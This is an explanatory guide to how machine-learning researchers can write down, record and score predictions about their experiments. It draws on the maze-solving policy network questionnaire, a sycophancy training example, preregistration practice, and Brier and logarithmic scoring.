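The biggest difference between the memory experiments and research is that a surprising research result may be wrong. The answers in the memory experiments were always correct, so paying more attention to a surprising one could only help. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that mix A will lower the rate of agreement, but a bug in the training code makes the rate rise. If confident errors are especially easy to correct, the researcher may remember the false result particularly well and abandon a true belief. Run-to-run noise could mislead them in the same way. The memory experiments did not test this risk, but it is a good reason to check the code and repeat a surprising run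 before drawing conclusions from it.

Even a small benefit would justify trying the exercise, because a prediction took only about two minutes in the Harvard classes, while an experiment can run overnight.

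## Choosing what to predict

A researcher can write down only a few predictions in two minutes, so they have to choose which experiments to predict, which quantity to predict in each, and how many questions to ask.

For practice, the most convenient experiments are those that finish soon and that the researcher would run anyway. Setting a rule in advance, such as predicting the first run of each day, helps because an impatient researcher may skip the prediction for the experiments they most want to see. This happened in the maze project, whose most striking experiment tested whether changing a single number inside the network would send the mouse to a chosen place. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's first account of its results, from March 2023, Alex Turner had a hunch that this would work but was too excited to record a prediction before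 trying it.

The team's questionnaire for readers asked for 45 credences, including 11 in an appendix. Most of the readers who replied skipped the appendix, and one answered only two questions. Fifteen of the credences concerned only three quantities. If the network behaves unexpectedly, such overlapping predictions all fail together, so they are weaker evidence about a forecaster than 15 separate predictions would be. Three or four questions about different quantities are probably enough for a routine experiment.

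### Kinds of question

Researchers can predict the *direction* of an effect, meaning whether a change will raise or lower the outcome. For example, they might predict whether data mix A will make the model agree with fewer false claims. Such questions are easy to write and score, but teams usually test changes they expect to help, so the answer often seems nearly certain beforehand.

A question about the *size* of a change can show that a researcher understands what a treatment does but habitually overestimates its effect. In the sycophancy example, the researcher's median forecast for mix A was a drop of 15 percentage points, and the actual drop was 9.

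In a *ranking* question, the researcher predicts which option will do best, which is often what the team needs to decide. The forecast for mix A's rate was fairly good, since the result fell inside the 80% interval, but the researcher ranked A first and B won. A researcher can also rank the options correctly while getting every size wrong.

Questions about a *qualitative pattern* test the explanation behind a forecast. The maze team recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Someone who thinks the vector controls how strongly the network seeks cheese should predict that adding it will make the mouse seek cheese more. But the team's later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving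 Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), reports that adding it had no such effect. The team came to think that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese at that spot. If so, adding it would do little, because the network can already detect the cheese.

Finally, a researcher can predict *technical failure*, such as a crashed run or a bug that spoils the measurement. Predicting this separately shows whether a miss came from a wrong idea about the model or from too much trust in the code. The maze reader combined both risks in one prediction by lowering a credence from 70% to 60% in case of a classifier mistake. If any such mistake would have made the statement false, the reduction implies a chance of about one in seven that the team would make one. Recording the 70% and the one in seven separately would have let the reader learn from both.

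### How much an answer can teach

Someone who is almost sure of an answer usually learns little from seeing it. Entropy makes this exact by measuring how much information an answer carries on average, in units called bits. An outcome to which the researcher gave probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. For a yes-or-no question with credence *p*, the average is

*H* = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

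If a researcher gives "yes" a probability of 90%, a "yes" provides 0.15 bits of information and a "no" provides 3.32, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The average is 1 bit for a 50% question, 0.81 for a 75% question, and 0.29 for a 95% question. Three or four 95% questions therefore provide about as much information as one 50% question.

These averages assume that the researcher is well calibrated. If statements given a 90% chance come true only 60% of the time, surprises are more frequent and the average rises to 1.42 bits. A researcher should therefore include some questions whose answers seem nearly certain, because they can't otherwise find out whether that certainty is justified.

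A question's entropy limits how much a researcher can learn from its answer, on average, about anything else, such as why a treatment works. The limit is 0.29 bits for a 95% question and one bit for a 50% question. But a high-entropy question may not be useful. Whether the first of two identical training runs will score higher than the second is a 50% question, and the answer shows only which run was luckier.

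A second test of a question is whether its answer would change what the researcher does next. Suppose the team will adopt mix A only if it brings the rate of agreement below 30%. Whether the rate falls below 30% is a better question than whether it falls below 38%, even if the researcher is equally unsure about both. If the team would run the same follow-up whatever the answer, the question may still be good practice, but one that affects a decision should take priority.

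### The maze questionnaire

TurnTrout's questionnaire is a useful example because readers answered it in public and the team later published results. It began with background facts. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and had no loops, the mouse always started at the bottom left, and training had continued until it reliably reached the cheese. The questionnaire also defined a "decision square", the fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. Without these details, readers would have had to guess the experimental setup as well as the result.

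Several questions used nested thresholds. For one, readers estimated the probability that the team could edit the network's activations so that the mouse reached the cheese at least 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, while reducing how often it reached the top-right corner by no more than a quarter. One reader answered 92%, 85%, 70% and 55%. Subtracting each probability from the one before it turns the answers into a rough distribution.

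| Reduction in how often the mouse reaches the cheese | Probability implied by the reader's answers |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 8% |
| 50% to 70% | 7% |
| 70% to 90% | 15% |
| 90% to 99% | 15% |
| 99% or more | 55% |

The probability of meeting a threshold can't rise as the threshold gets harder to meet. On a different question, another reader gave 30% to something happening at least a quarter of the time but 45% to it happening at least half the time. The five answers added up to 100%, so the reader had probably taken the thresholds as separate ranges. A worked example at the top of the questionnaire might have prevented this.

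One question did require readers' credences to add up to one across three accounts of the network: it plans towards a single objective, it has several goals that different situations activate, or it has "something else weirder". This format works only if exactly one option can be true, but a network could have several goals and also be weirder than anyone expected. One reader gave the third option 99% and wrote "depends on your definition" beside the second.

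Two questions began "We will conclude that". One continued with the statement about retraining and editing the network, and the other with the claim that the network combined a part that pursues cheese with a part that heads for the top-right corner. One reader answered both with "conclude what you want". Other readers gave credences, which ranged from 60% to 95% for the statement about retraining. But the team favoured shard theory, which holds that trained agents have several goals that different situations activate, so it might sincerely conclude what it had hoped to find. A better question would have named a measurement, such as whether a day of retraining changed the mouse's behaviour more than a day of editing.

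### How the answers compare with the results

The question about making the mouse avoid the cheese has only an approximate answer, because it was about how often the mouse would reach the cheese and the available figure covers only its choice at the decision square. In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at that square from 81% to 3%, a reduction of about 96%. The mouse also became more likely to take the route to the corner. The result suggests that the team met the 50%, 70% and 90% thresholds but not the 99% one.

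Another question was how much of the network the team would have to edit to send the mouse to a range of places. Readers gave the strictest threshold, 0.01% of the activations, credences from 1% to 40%. Mini and colleagues found that changing one of the 32,768 activations in one layer, about 0.003%, often redirected the mouse, though not to arbitrary places. But the question also required the edit to work "easily" in at least 75% of mazes, while Mini and colleagues measured how probable the edit made the route to each target. A reader who gave 40% to the strictest threshold and one who gave 75% to "not possible" could therefore both claim to have been right.

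Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals, which depend on the situation. If they are right, a reader who had given this explanation a 60% probability predicted well, and one who had given 80% to a single goal predicted badly.

The appendix contained more precise questions about which distances would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese when the team controlled for the other distances. Peli and Alex, two members of the team, later published an analysis of 5,239 mazes that bears on these questions. The table compares their results with one reader's credences.

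| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when... | Reader's credence | What the analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| the cheese is closer to the top-right square in a straight line | 90% | Strong evidence that this is true |
| the cheese is fewer steps from the top-right square | 92% | True when considered alone, but reversed when other distances were included |
| the cheese is fewer steps from the decision square | 73% | Strong evidence that this is true |
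| the cheese is closer to the decision square in a straight line | 70% | Weak evidence that this is true |

The reader's most confident statement can't be clearly judged right or wrong because the distances are closely related. Cheese that is many steps from the corner is usually also far away in a straight line, so the estimated effect of one distance depends on which others the analysis includes. Peli and Alex declined to interpret effects that changed direction depending on which other distances were included. According to the questionnaire, the analysis would control for "the other factors on the list", but the list contained overlapping versions of the same few distances. A safer question would have been how often the mouse takes the cheese in two sets of mazes that differ in only one distance.

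Broad predictions cause trouble later, when people read more into them. In the project's early days, Turner was 60% confident that adding and subtracting vectors like the cheese vector could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. After the technique became popular, he claimed credit in a comment on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* for having given 60% to its being "a big deal for LLMs". His original prediction was about whether the technique would work, so it doesn't show that he foresaw its importance, though he may deserve credit for that too.

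### Turning a vague hypothesis into four questions

One reader of TurnTrout's questionnaire asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if a given assumption were true and if it were false. The reader pointed out that someone who knows only that a prediction failed can easily explain the failure away and keep the assumptions they are most attached to.

Suppose a researcher in the sycophancy example believes that mix A "teaches the model to check claims". This is too vague to score, and there is a rival explanation, which is that mix A simply teaches the model to disagree more often. The researcher could replace the hypothesis with four questions:

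1. With how many of the 500 false claims will the model agree?
2. If the team also tests 500 true claims, will agreement with those fall by less than 5 percentage points?
3. Mix A contains no medical examples. Will agreement with false medical claims still fall by at least 5 points?
4. If two people grade 50 answers by hand, will they agree with the automatic judge on at least 45?

The first question measures the size of the effect. The second best separates the two explanations, because a model that has only learned to disagree should also reject true claims. The third tests how widely the effect spreads, and the fourth checks the measurement.

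Suppose the researcher finds the two explanations equally likely. They think a fall of less than 5 points has an 80% chance if the model checks claims and a 20% chance if it merely disagrees more, so they give it a 50% chance overall. If the fall is less than 5 points, their credence that the model checks claims should rise to 80%. Otherwise it should drop to 20%. The answer gives them 1 bit of information, about 0.28 bits of which concerns which explanation is right. The first question may be just as uncertain, but if both explanations predict similar agreement with false claims, its answer will barely help the researcher choose between them.

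### Practising on published papers

Published papers can provide many more rounds of practice than a researcher's own experiments, because the results already exist. A colleague removes the abstract, results, figures and discussion from a paper and leaves the research question and methods. The researcher writes down predictions and then reads the removed sections.

The title may still give away the main finding. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, for instance, implies that the team managed to control the network. Details inside the paper make better questions. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels (grids of activations) that seemed to track the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze, and checked whether the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed. A reader could predict how often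 this happened when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and how often when it was in different places. The answers were 11% and 40%. If the channels had carried only the location of the cheese, the first figure should have been close to zero.

Follow-up studies are also useful, because the earlier paper gives the researcher something to reason from. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* builds on the maze work. Before reading it, someone who knows about the cheese channels could predict whether an agent with several targets would also have specialised channels. In the study, the channels did not specialise.

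The main risk is that the researcher already knows the answer, perhaps from a talk or a half-remembered post. One reader of the maze questionnaire had discussed the results with the team and offered to answer as if he had not. Fischhoff's students tried to do the same and mostly failed, so discarding such a prediction is better than correcting it. Researchers are less likely to know the results of recent papers from a neighbouring field.

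Researchers should keep their scores for predicting published results separate from those for their own experiments. Published methods usually work, so someone who learned from papers how often to expect success would be too optimistic about their own untested ideas.

### Whether scoring rewards safe experiments

If a laboratory scores its researchers on their predictions, they may start choosing experiments with obvious results. Someone who only repeated well-known findings could build up an almost perfect record without discovering anything.

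Measuring skill against a baseline forecast removes much of this incentive, because a sensible baseline also predicts the obvious results and nobody gets credit for matching it. In the maze study, always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of the mazes with a decision square, so a forecaster who was right 70% of the time would have shown no skill. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, 11 percentage points better than the baseline.

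The baseline has to account for what everyone already knows. If a treatment has worked in ten similar experiments, a baseline of "no change" is too easy to beat, and a researcher could earn credit by testing that treatment again. The average effect in those ten experiments would be a fairer baseline. The laboratory can also have everyone predict the same experiments, so that nobody gains by picking easy ones.

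Researchers may still avoid predicting experiments whose results are uncertain because they don't want to be wrong in public. TurnTrout wrote that nobody should think less of someone who predicts wrongly than of someone who doesn't predict. A laboratory could adopt the same attitude, and researchers would be more likely to trust it if managers kept prediction scores out of decisions about pay and promotion.

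A laboratory should never rank experiments by how well people predicted their results, because the experiments it least needed to run would come first. Ranking the worst-predicted experiments first would be no better, since it would favour those whose results depend mostly on run-to-run noise.

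## Writing the prediction down and keeping an honest record

A researcher can learn from a prediction only if they can later tell exactly what they expected, and from which experiment. Filling in the same short form every time helps. The entry below is for mix A in the sycophancy example, with some new invented details. Before training starts, the researcher fills in every row down to the date. They add the result and score afterwards.

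| Field | Entry for mix A |
|---|---|
| Experiment version | Version 1: current chat model, 4,000 examples from mix A, one pass through the data, seed 1, automatic judge version 2 |
| Quantity | Share of the 500 false claims that the model agrees with after training |
| Baseline value | 40% (untreated model, same prompts and judge) |
| Forecast | 75% credence in a rate below 30%; median 25%; 80% interval 15% to 35%; lowest of the three mixes |
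| Reasons | Nine earlier mixes lowered the rate by a median of 11 points; mix A has more examples of polite correction, so add 4 points |
| Already known | Results of the nine earlier mixes; nothing yet from A, B or C |
| Resolution rule | True if the judge marks fewer than 150 of the 500 final answers as agreement, false if 150 or more; void if training stops early or more than 10 answers are unreadable |
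| Date | 3 March, 17:40, before launch |
| Result | 155 of 500, or 31% |
| Score | Statement false (Brier score 0.56); median 6 points too low; result inside the interval; ranking wrong |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Here the score is 0.75², or about 0.56.

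The "already known" row matters because a forecast deserves less credit if the researcher has already seen related results. On the form in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, researchers state whether they have accessed the test data in any way. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks for more: how many prompt versions the researcher tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Someone who tried fifteen prompts and kept one may have kept it because it produced the pattern they now predict.

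### Arriving at the numbers

The easiest starting point is similar experiments the team has already run. Suppose the nine earlier mixes lowered the rate by 1, 4, 6, 8, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 21 percentage points. The median drop is 11 points, so the starting forecast for mix A is 29%.

The same list also gives an 80% interval. If mix A is much like the other nine, its drop is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest among the ten. It has a 10% chance of being the smallest and a 10% chance of being the largest, which leaves an 80% chance that it falls between 1 and 21 points, the smallest and largest of the other nine drops. The interval therefore runs from 19% to 39%. With only four earlier mixes, the range between the smallest and largest drops would have just a 60% chance of containing the next one, so an 80% interval would have to be wider than that range.

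Next, the researcher adjusts for what is different about this experiment. Mix A has more examples of polite correction, so the researcher guesses at their effect and lowers the median by another 4 points, from 29% to 25%, with an interval of 15% to 35%. Recording the starting point and the adjustment separately lets the researcher check whether adjustments help. Here the adjustment made the forecast worse, because the result of 31% was closer to 29% than to 25%.

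The researcher should then ask what could put the result outside the interval. The rate might stay above 35% if 4,000 examples are too few to change the model, or if the judge wrongly counts polite replies as agreement. It might fall below 15% if the model learns to contradict everything. If the reasons on one side seem to add up to more than a 10% chance of a miss, the interval is too narrow on that side.

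Finally, the researcher checks that the answers agree with each other. On a normal curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median. That distance is 10 points here, so one standard deviation is about 7.8 points. A rate of 30% is 5 points, or 0.64 standard deviations, above the median. About 74% of the curve lies below it, which is close enough to the stated credence of 75%. On the same curve, mix A has only a 3% chance of backfiring and pushing the rate above 40%. If the researcher thinks that chance is 10%, the top of the interval should be 40%.

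### Missing entries and early looks

A record becomes misleading if the researcher logs only some predictions. Suppose someone makes 40 predictions at 70% confidence and 28 come true, so they are perfectly calibrated. If they fail to log six of the twelve misses, the record will have 28 correct predictions out of 34, or 82%, and they will wrongly conclude that they should be more confident. Numbering the entries in order and having the launch script require an entry number for each experiment would prevent most of these gaps.

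Some teams keep similar records of whole projects. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a catalogue of past attempts that people and AI agents can add to but not edit. The team shelved any idea that did not clear a fixed effect-size threshold. They designed software to enforce these rules on AI agents, but did not deploy it.

A researcher who has seen the training curves from the first hour of a run is forecasting only the rest of it, which is usually easier than forecasting the whole run. If they want to revise their forecast then, they can write a second entry that states what they have seen, and score it separately. Seeing the result for mix B also tells them something about mix A, so they should record all three forecasts before opening any of the results.

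A forecast can also be wrong because it assumes that a model will keep following a rule it learned early in training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models and tested whether they followed simple grammar rules, such as continuing "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". One model trained on web text was right 94% of the time by step 925 but almost always wrong by step 3,500 of the same run, although the training data still contained examples of the rule.

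Li and Sreedhar kept one of the most detailed prediction records published in machine learning. They committed each prediction to version control (software that stores every dated version of a file) before reading the relevant data. To guard against looking at results early, they trained 18 more runs and had not evaluated any of them when they submitted the paper. They are saving these runs to test predictions they have already written down.

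### Changed experiments and loose rules

Experiments often change after someone has predicted their results. The team might remove 60 of the 500 prompts as ambiguous, or a provider might update the model that grades the answers. Such changes are easier to spot if the researcher follows Vaccaro's recommendation to record the full text of every prompt and the exact version of every model, including any that grades answers. For models accessed over the internet, she also recommends recording the date of access, because a provider may change a model without changing its name.

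Such details can change the result. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models, like people, shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in the model, the wording, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed a strong effect, some none and some the reverse.

If an entry has to change, the researcher can void it and write a new one, provided nobody has seen the result. Planned changes are easier to handle. Vaccaro allows rules such as making the questions harder if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%, as long as the researcher writes the rule down beforehand. Limiting the number of changes also helps. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalized content, warns that developers may keep changing a system or its test until the result looks good. Its team capped the number of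 modifications, kept every failed attempt, and stopped counting a test set as independent evidence once they had seen it.

Loose resolution rules let researchers score their own predictions generously. "Mix A will clearly reduce sycophancy" could be judged true or false if the sycophancy rate turns out to be 31%. Even "below 30%" doesn't specify whether to measure the final version of the model or the best one, or how to count an answer that changes the subject. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that the criteria for which future models qualify for a study should be precise enough for a third party to apply, which is a good standard for resolution rules too. A researcher can test a rule by inventing three results that would be hard to judge and asking a colleague to apply the rule to them.

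A precise rule can still measure the wrong thing. Li and Sreedhar predicted which grammar rules a model would lose, using a program that counted supporting examples in the training text. After two predictions failed, they found that the program had missed many examples in web text. A simpler count fitted the results better. Li and Sreedhar still recorded both predictions as failures, and saved the version based on the simpler count for a test on new data. A researcher who finds a better measure after seeing the result can do the same.

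### Failed runs and one-sided debugging

Some runs can't fairly show whether a prediction was right, for instance because training crashed. A researcher might void a prediction over a crash when the results were going against it, but overlook a similar fault when they were supporting it. The researcher should therefore write down before the run what would void the prediction, and this rule should not depend on whether the prediction came true.

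Li and Sreedhar voided a prediction if its measurement failed a check set beforehand, or if editing the training data also damaged unrelated abilities. Of their 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were void, so they were right 65% of the time, leaving out the void ones. One of the failed predictions missed by only 0.008, and at least one void prediction would otherwise have passed. They registered measures, thresholds and directions, which is enough to count successes but not to measure calibration.

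Void entries should stay in the record with their reasons, because it is worth knowing if, say, a quarter of someone's predictions are void. Li and Sreedhar kept the files from failed builds under new names. They also barred themselves from adding seeds after reading a verdict, since researchers could otherwise repeat an experiment until the average gave the result they wanted.

Debugging only until the result matches the prediction is hard to notice, because every bug the researcher fixes is real. Suppose a researcher runs 100 experiments and predicts an improvement in each. The treatment works in 60 of them, but bugs reverse the result in 10% of runs, so six successes look like failures and four failures look like successes. If the researcher investigates only the disappointing results and fixes every bug there, the record will show 64 successes. The error is small, but all four remaining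 mistakes agree with the researcher's predictions, so the experiments that most need checking are the ones that seem to have gone well.

The remedy is to run the same checks on every experiment before looking at the main result. In the sycophancy example, the team could confirm that the untreated model still scores about 40%, read a sample of the training data as the model receives it, and grade 50 answers by hand. If that takes too long, they can check a random sample of the expected results as carefully as the surprising ones. When they find a bug, they should fix it and rerun all three mixes, including those whose results they liked. The record should keep both the original and the corrected results. The original result shows whether the researcher's forecast of technical failure was right, and the corrected one settles the forecast about mix A.

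A colleague can do the scoring, and should see the result and the resolution rule but not the forecast. Li and Sreedhar used a second program for this in their main set of interventions. They wrote it from the text of the predictions, without relying on the first program's code, and they required both programs to give the same verdicts on made-up data before the team read any real results. This also caught scoring mistakes before anyone could know which verdict a mistake would favour.

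### Timestamps, locks and tools

If a researcher can quietly edit an old forecast, the record is no more reliable than memory, so entries should lock when the run starts. A researcher who changes their mind or notices a typing error can add a dated note below the original.

A text file under version control is a free way to record predictions and results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* suggests version control as a lightweight method for machine learning, where most projects already use it. The researcher makes one commit (a saved version) with the forecast before launching the experiment, and another with the result. The date on a commit comes from the researcher's own computer, so they can change it. That hardly matters to someone practising alone, but convincing other people requires a date the researcher doesn't control, which they can get by posting the entry in a team chat.

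*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies of a language model, published a hash of its plan, a string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use the hash to check a copy of the plan, but the team acknowledges that only its own private repository records when the team froze the plan. The analysis also stops if one of the study's scripts no longer matches its hash. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what neural networks learn about fluids, the code would not open the sealed test data unless the team had committed the plan and left it unmodified. A laboratory could similarly write a script that displays a result only if a locked forecast exists.

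Websites for recording predictions take less setting up. *Fatebook* announces a standalone site of the same name, where a user types in a question and a probability and later gets an email reminder to mark the question yes, no or ambiguous. The site can set the reminder date from a phrase such as "in two weeks". Once questions are marked, it calculates the user's Brier score and draws a calibration chart. Teams can also use it within Slack, which makes it easy for several people to forecast the same experiment.

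The yes-or-no format suits credences better than intervals. To record the forecast for mix A, a researcher could enter "below 15%", "below 25%", "below 30%" and "below 35%" as four questions, with credences of 10%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Privacy may also matter for unpublished work. Predictions are private unless the user shares them. The developer says that he and two others can access the database, but they promise not to look without permission. The team could keep the reasons, code version and full resolution rule in its own file, and enter a short question on the site to get the reminder and the score.

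### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers began organizing preregistration before most of these tools existed. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes a small trial in computer vision in 2019 and a pilot at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2020. For the 2021 workshop, researchers submitted proposals of up to five pages with no results. Reviewers judged the question and the design, and the researchers ran the experiments after acceptance. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 papers, and *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the 2021 workshop's website, lists ten accepted proposals.

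This kind of review is slow. In 2021, proposals were due in September, decisions came in late October, and the papers with results were due the following spring. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people use "preregistration" both for this process and for filing a dated plan that nobody reviews. Only the second is practical for an experiment that runs overnight. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) argues for preregistering studies of language technology and reports that, in its authors' experience, doing so adds little work.

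*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* reports interviews with six PhD students doing machine-learning research, which show where people struggle with a preregistration form. In a 90-minute session, each student built a model to predict signs of depression in teenagers from a survey of American school students. They filled in one form before training, covering the outcome, the data and the measure of success, and another before testing, covering the final model and any changes of plan. The interviewers had scrambled the outcomes in the data that students saw beforehand, so nobody could look for correlations early.

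Several students treated the first form as a list of options. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, predicting either a category or a number, and another considered two ways of filling in missing answers. The interviewers had to remind several students to commit to one option. The form did hold one student to a plan. The student had registered the mean for filling in missing answers and kept to it, despite coming to prefer the mode (the most common answer).

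The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the model did worse on the test data than expected. Three would have followed the plan. The other three described steps that reused the test data, such as shrinking the model or changing its settings. Reusing the data this way would make the final accuracy look better than it was unless they reported every attempt. Still, five of the six students saw clear value in the procedure. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the forms improved their work. It does suggest that a form won't make a researcher precise or disciplined unless a colleague reads the entry before it locks.

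*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and cites evidence from other fields that researchers recommend it even though it can cause stress and lengthen projects. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require it for experiments on AI agents. Horton and colleagues doubt the benefit of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is a further reason to register, because a researcher can try many versions and report only the one that worked. A prediction record is open to the same problem, since someone whose forecast fails can easily run a slightly different experiment and log that one instead.

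*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a way to prevent researchers from seeing results before they register a study. They register their prompts, their analysis and a rule for choosing a model, then wait for a company to release a new model that qualifies. A prompt tuned to get the desired answer from one model often fails on another, so the new model provides a fairer test. Researchers who want to practise forecasting could write down how they expect the next model to score on tests they already use, before it is released.

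## Scoring yes-or-no predictions

After using the resolution rule to decide whether a statement was true, the researcher can score the credence they gave it. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a credence and an outcome into a number. It is more informative than counting how often the researcher was on the right side of 50%, where a correct prediction at 51% counts as much as one at 99%. Researchers who see their scores regularly will be tempted to choose credences that improve them, so the formula should give them the best expected score when they report the credence they actually hold.

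Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could end up "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected in order to score better. A *proper* scoring rule removes this incentive because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Counting right and wrong answers is proper but not strictly proper, since someone who believes a result is 75% likely loses nothing by reporting 99%.

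### Why the error is squared

The obvious way to score a credence is by its distance from the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a researcher believes that a statement has probability *q* but reports *p*. The distance is 1 − *p* if the statement is true and *p* if it is false, so the researcher expects an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

If *q* is 75%, the expected penalty is 0.75 − 0.5*p*, which falls as *p* rises. Honestly reporting 75% gives 0.375, while reporting 100% gives 0.25. Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that, under this rule, forecasters can always lower their expected penalty by moving a forecast to 0% or 100%, unless they believe the probability is exactly 50%.

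Squaring the distance solves the problem. The expected penalty becomes

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The researcher's report, *q*, affects only the (*p* − *q*)² term of the expected penalty, which is zero when *q* equals the researcher's belief, *p*, and positive otherwise. If the researcher's belief is 75%, the expected penalty is 0.1875 for reporting 75%, 0.21 for reporting 90% and 0.25 for reporting 100%.

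The squared distance is the Brier score used in the record for mix A, and a researcher's overall Brier score is the average over all their predictions. Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1. Scores from different sources can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

### How the Brier and logarithmic scores treat confident errors

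The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log score. It equals log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the researcher gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and lower is again better. The formula is the one given earlier for the information an outcome carries, so the score is in bits.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 bits |
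| 90% | 0.01 | 0.15 bits |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.42 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 2 bits |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.32 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.64 bits |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The two scores differ most at the bottom of the table. Someone who gave the actual outcome 1% rather than 10% has a Brier score only 0.17 higher, but twice the log score. A single wrong prediction made with complete certainty makes the average log score infinite, however good the other predictions are. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from a comparison of four organizations' solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had an infinite average log score but the third-best Brier score of the four.

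Whether the Brier score or the log score is fairer depends on how bad it is to rule something out wrongly. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the log score treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". But that severity may be appropriate for rare and dangerous events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) finds that, for an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A forecaster who says such an earthquake is impossible therefore does no worse, on average, than one who says its chance is 2 in 1,000.

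Greenberg (2018) explains in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that when predictions are independent, the sum of their log scores shows the probability the forecaster gave to the whole set of outcomes. For example, a total of 10 bits means a joint probability of 1 in 1,024.

Greenberg, who helped design an app for practising calibration, speculates that the log score could make beginners afraid to be confident even when they should be, because they make some very bad predictions and suffer huge losses. His solution is to cap the credences people can enter and rescale the score so that a prediction at 50% scores zero. With a cap of 99% and a top score of 10 points, a prediction at 75% earns about 6 points if it is right and loses about 10 if it is wrong. A wrong prediction at 99% loses 57 points.

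The Brier score is probably the better default for routine experiments, because it is easy to calculate and one badly wrong prediction can't dominate it. A team that cares about rare outcomes, such as a data mix making the model much more sycophantic, can also calculate the log score and keep credences between 1% and 99%.

### A near miss with a bad score

In the sycophancy example, the researcher was 75% confident that the rate for mix A would be below 30%. It was 31%, so the prediction got a Brier score of 0.5625 and a log score of 2 bits. A prediction of 50% would have scored 0.25 and 1 bit.

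That is a harsh result for such a small miss, since six fewer agreements out of 500 would have made the statement true. If the model's underlying rate is exactly 31%, the rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, before counting run-to-run noise. A new set of 500 similar prompts would then give a rate below 30% about three times in ten, and in those cases the same forecast would have a Brier score of 0.0625.

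The score is still proper, because a researcher who expects noise should allow for it in the credence. But a threshold question ignores how close the result was to the threshold, so rates of 31% and 60% give the same score. Asking about several thresholds helps. If the researcher had entered the forecast for mix A as four questions, with thresholds of 15%, 25%, 30% and 35%, the average Brier score would have been 0.21, slightly better than entering 50% for each. Scores designed for numerical forecasts take this idea further and give credit for near misses.

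### Separating calibration from discrimination

A mediocre Brier score doesn't tell a researcher what to improve. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty.

Murphy called the first two parts reliability and resolution. To calculate them, the researcher groups the predictions by credence and finds how often the statements in each group came true. The table shows an invented record of 20 predictions, of which 10 came true.

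| Credence | Predictions | Came true | Sum of squared errors | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 2.50 | 10 × (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.40 | 10 × (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.40 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1.40 | 5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.20 | 5 × (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.05 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0.80 | 5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0 | 5 × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.45 |
| Total | 20 | 10 (50%) | 4.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
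| Total ÷ 20 | | | 0.235 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

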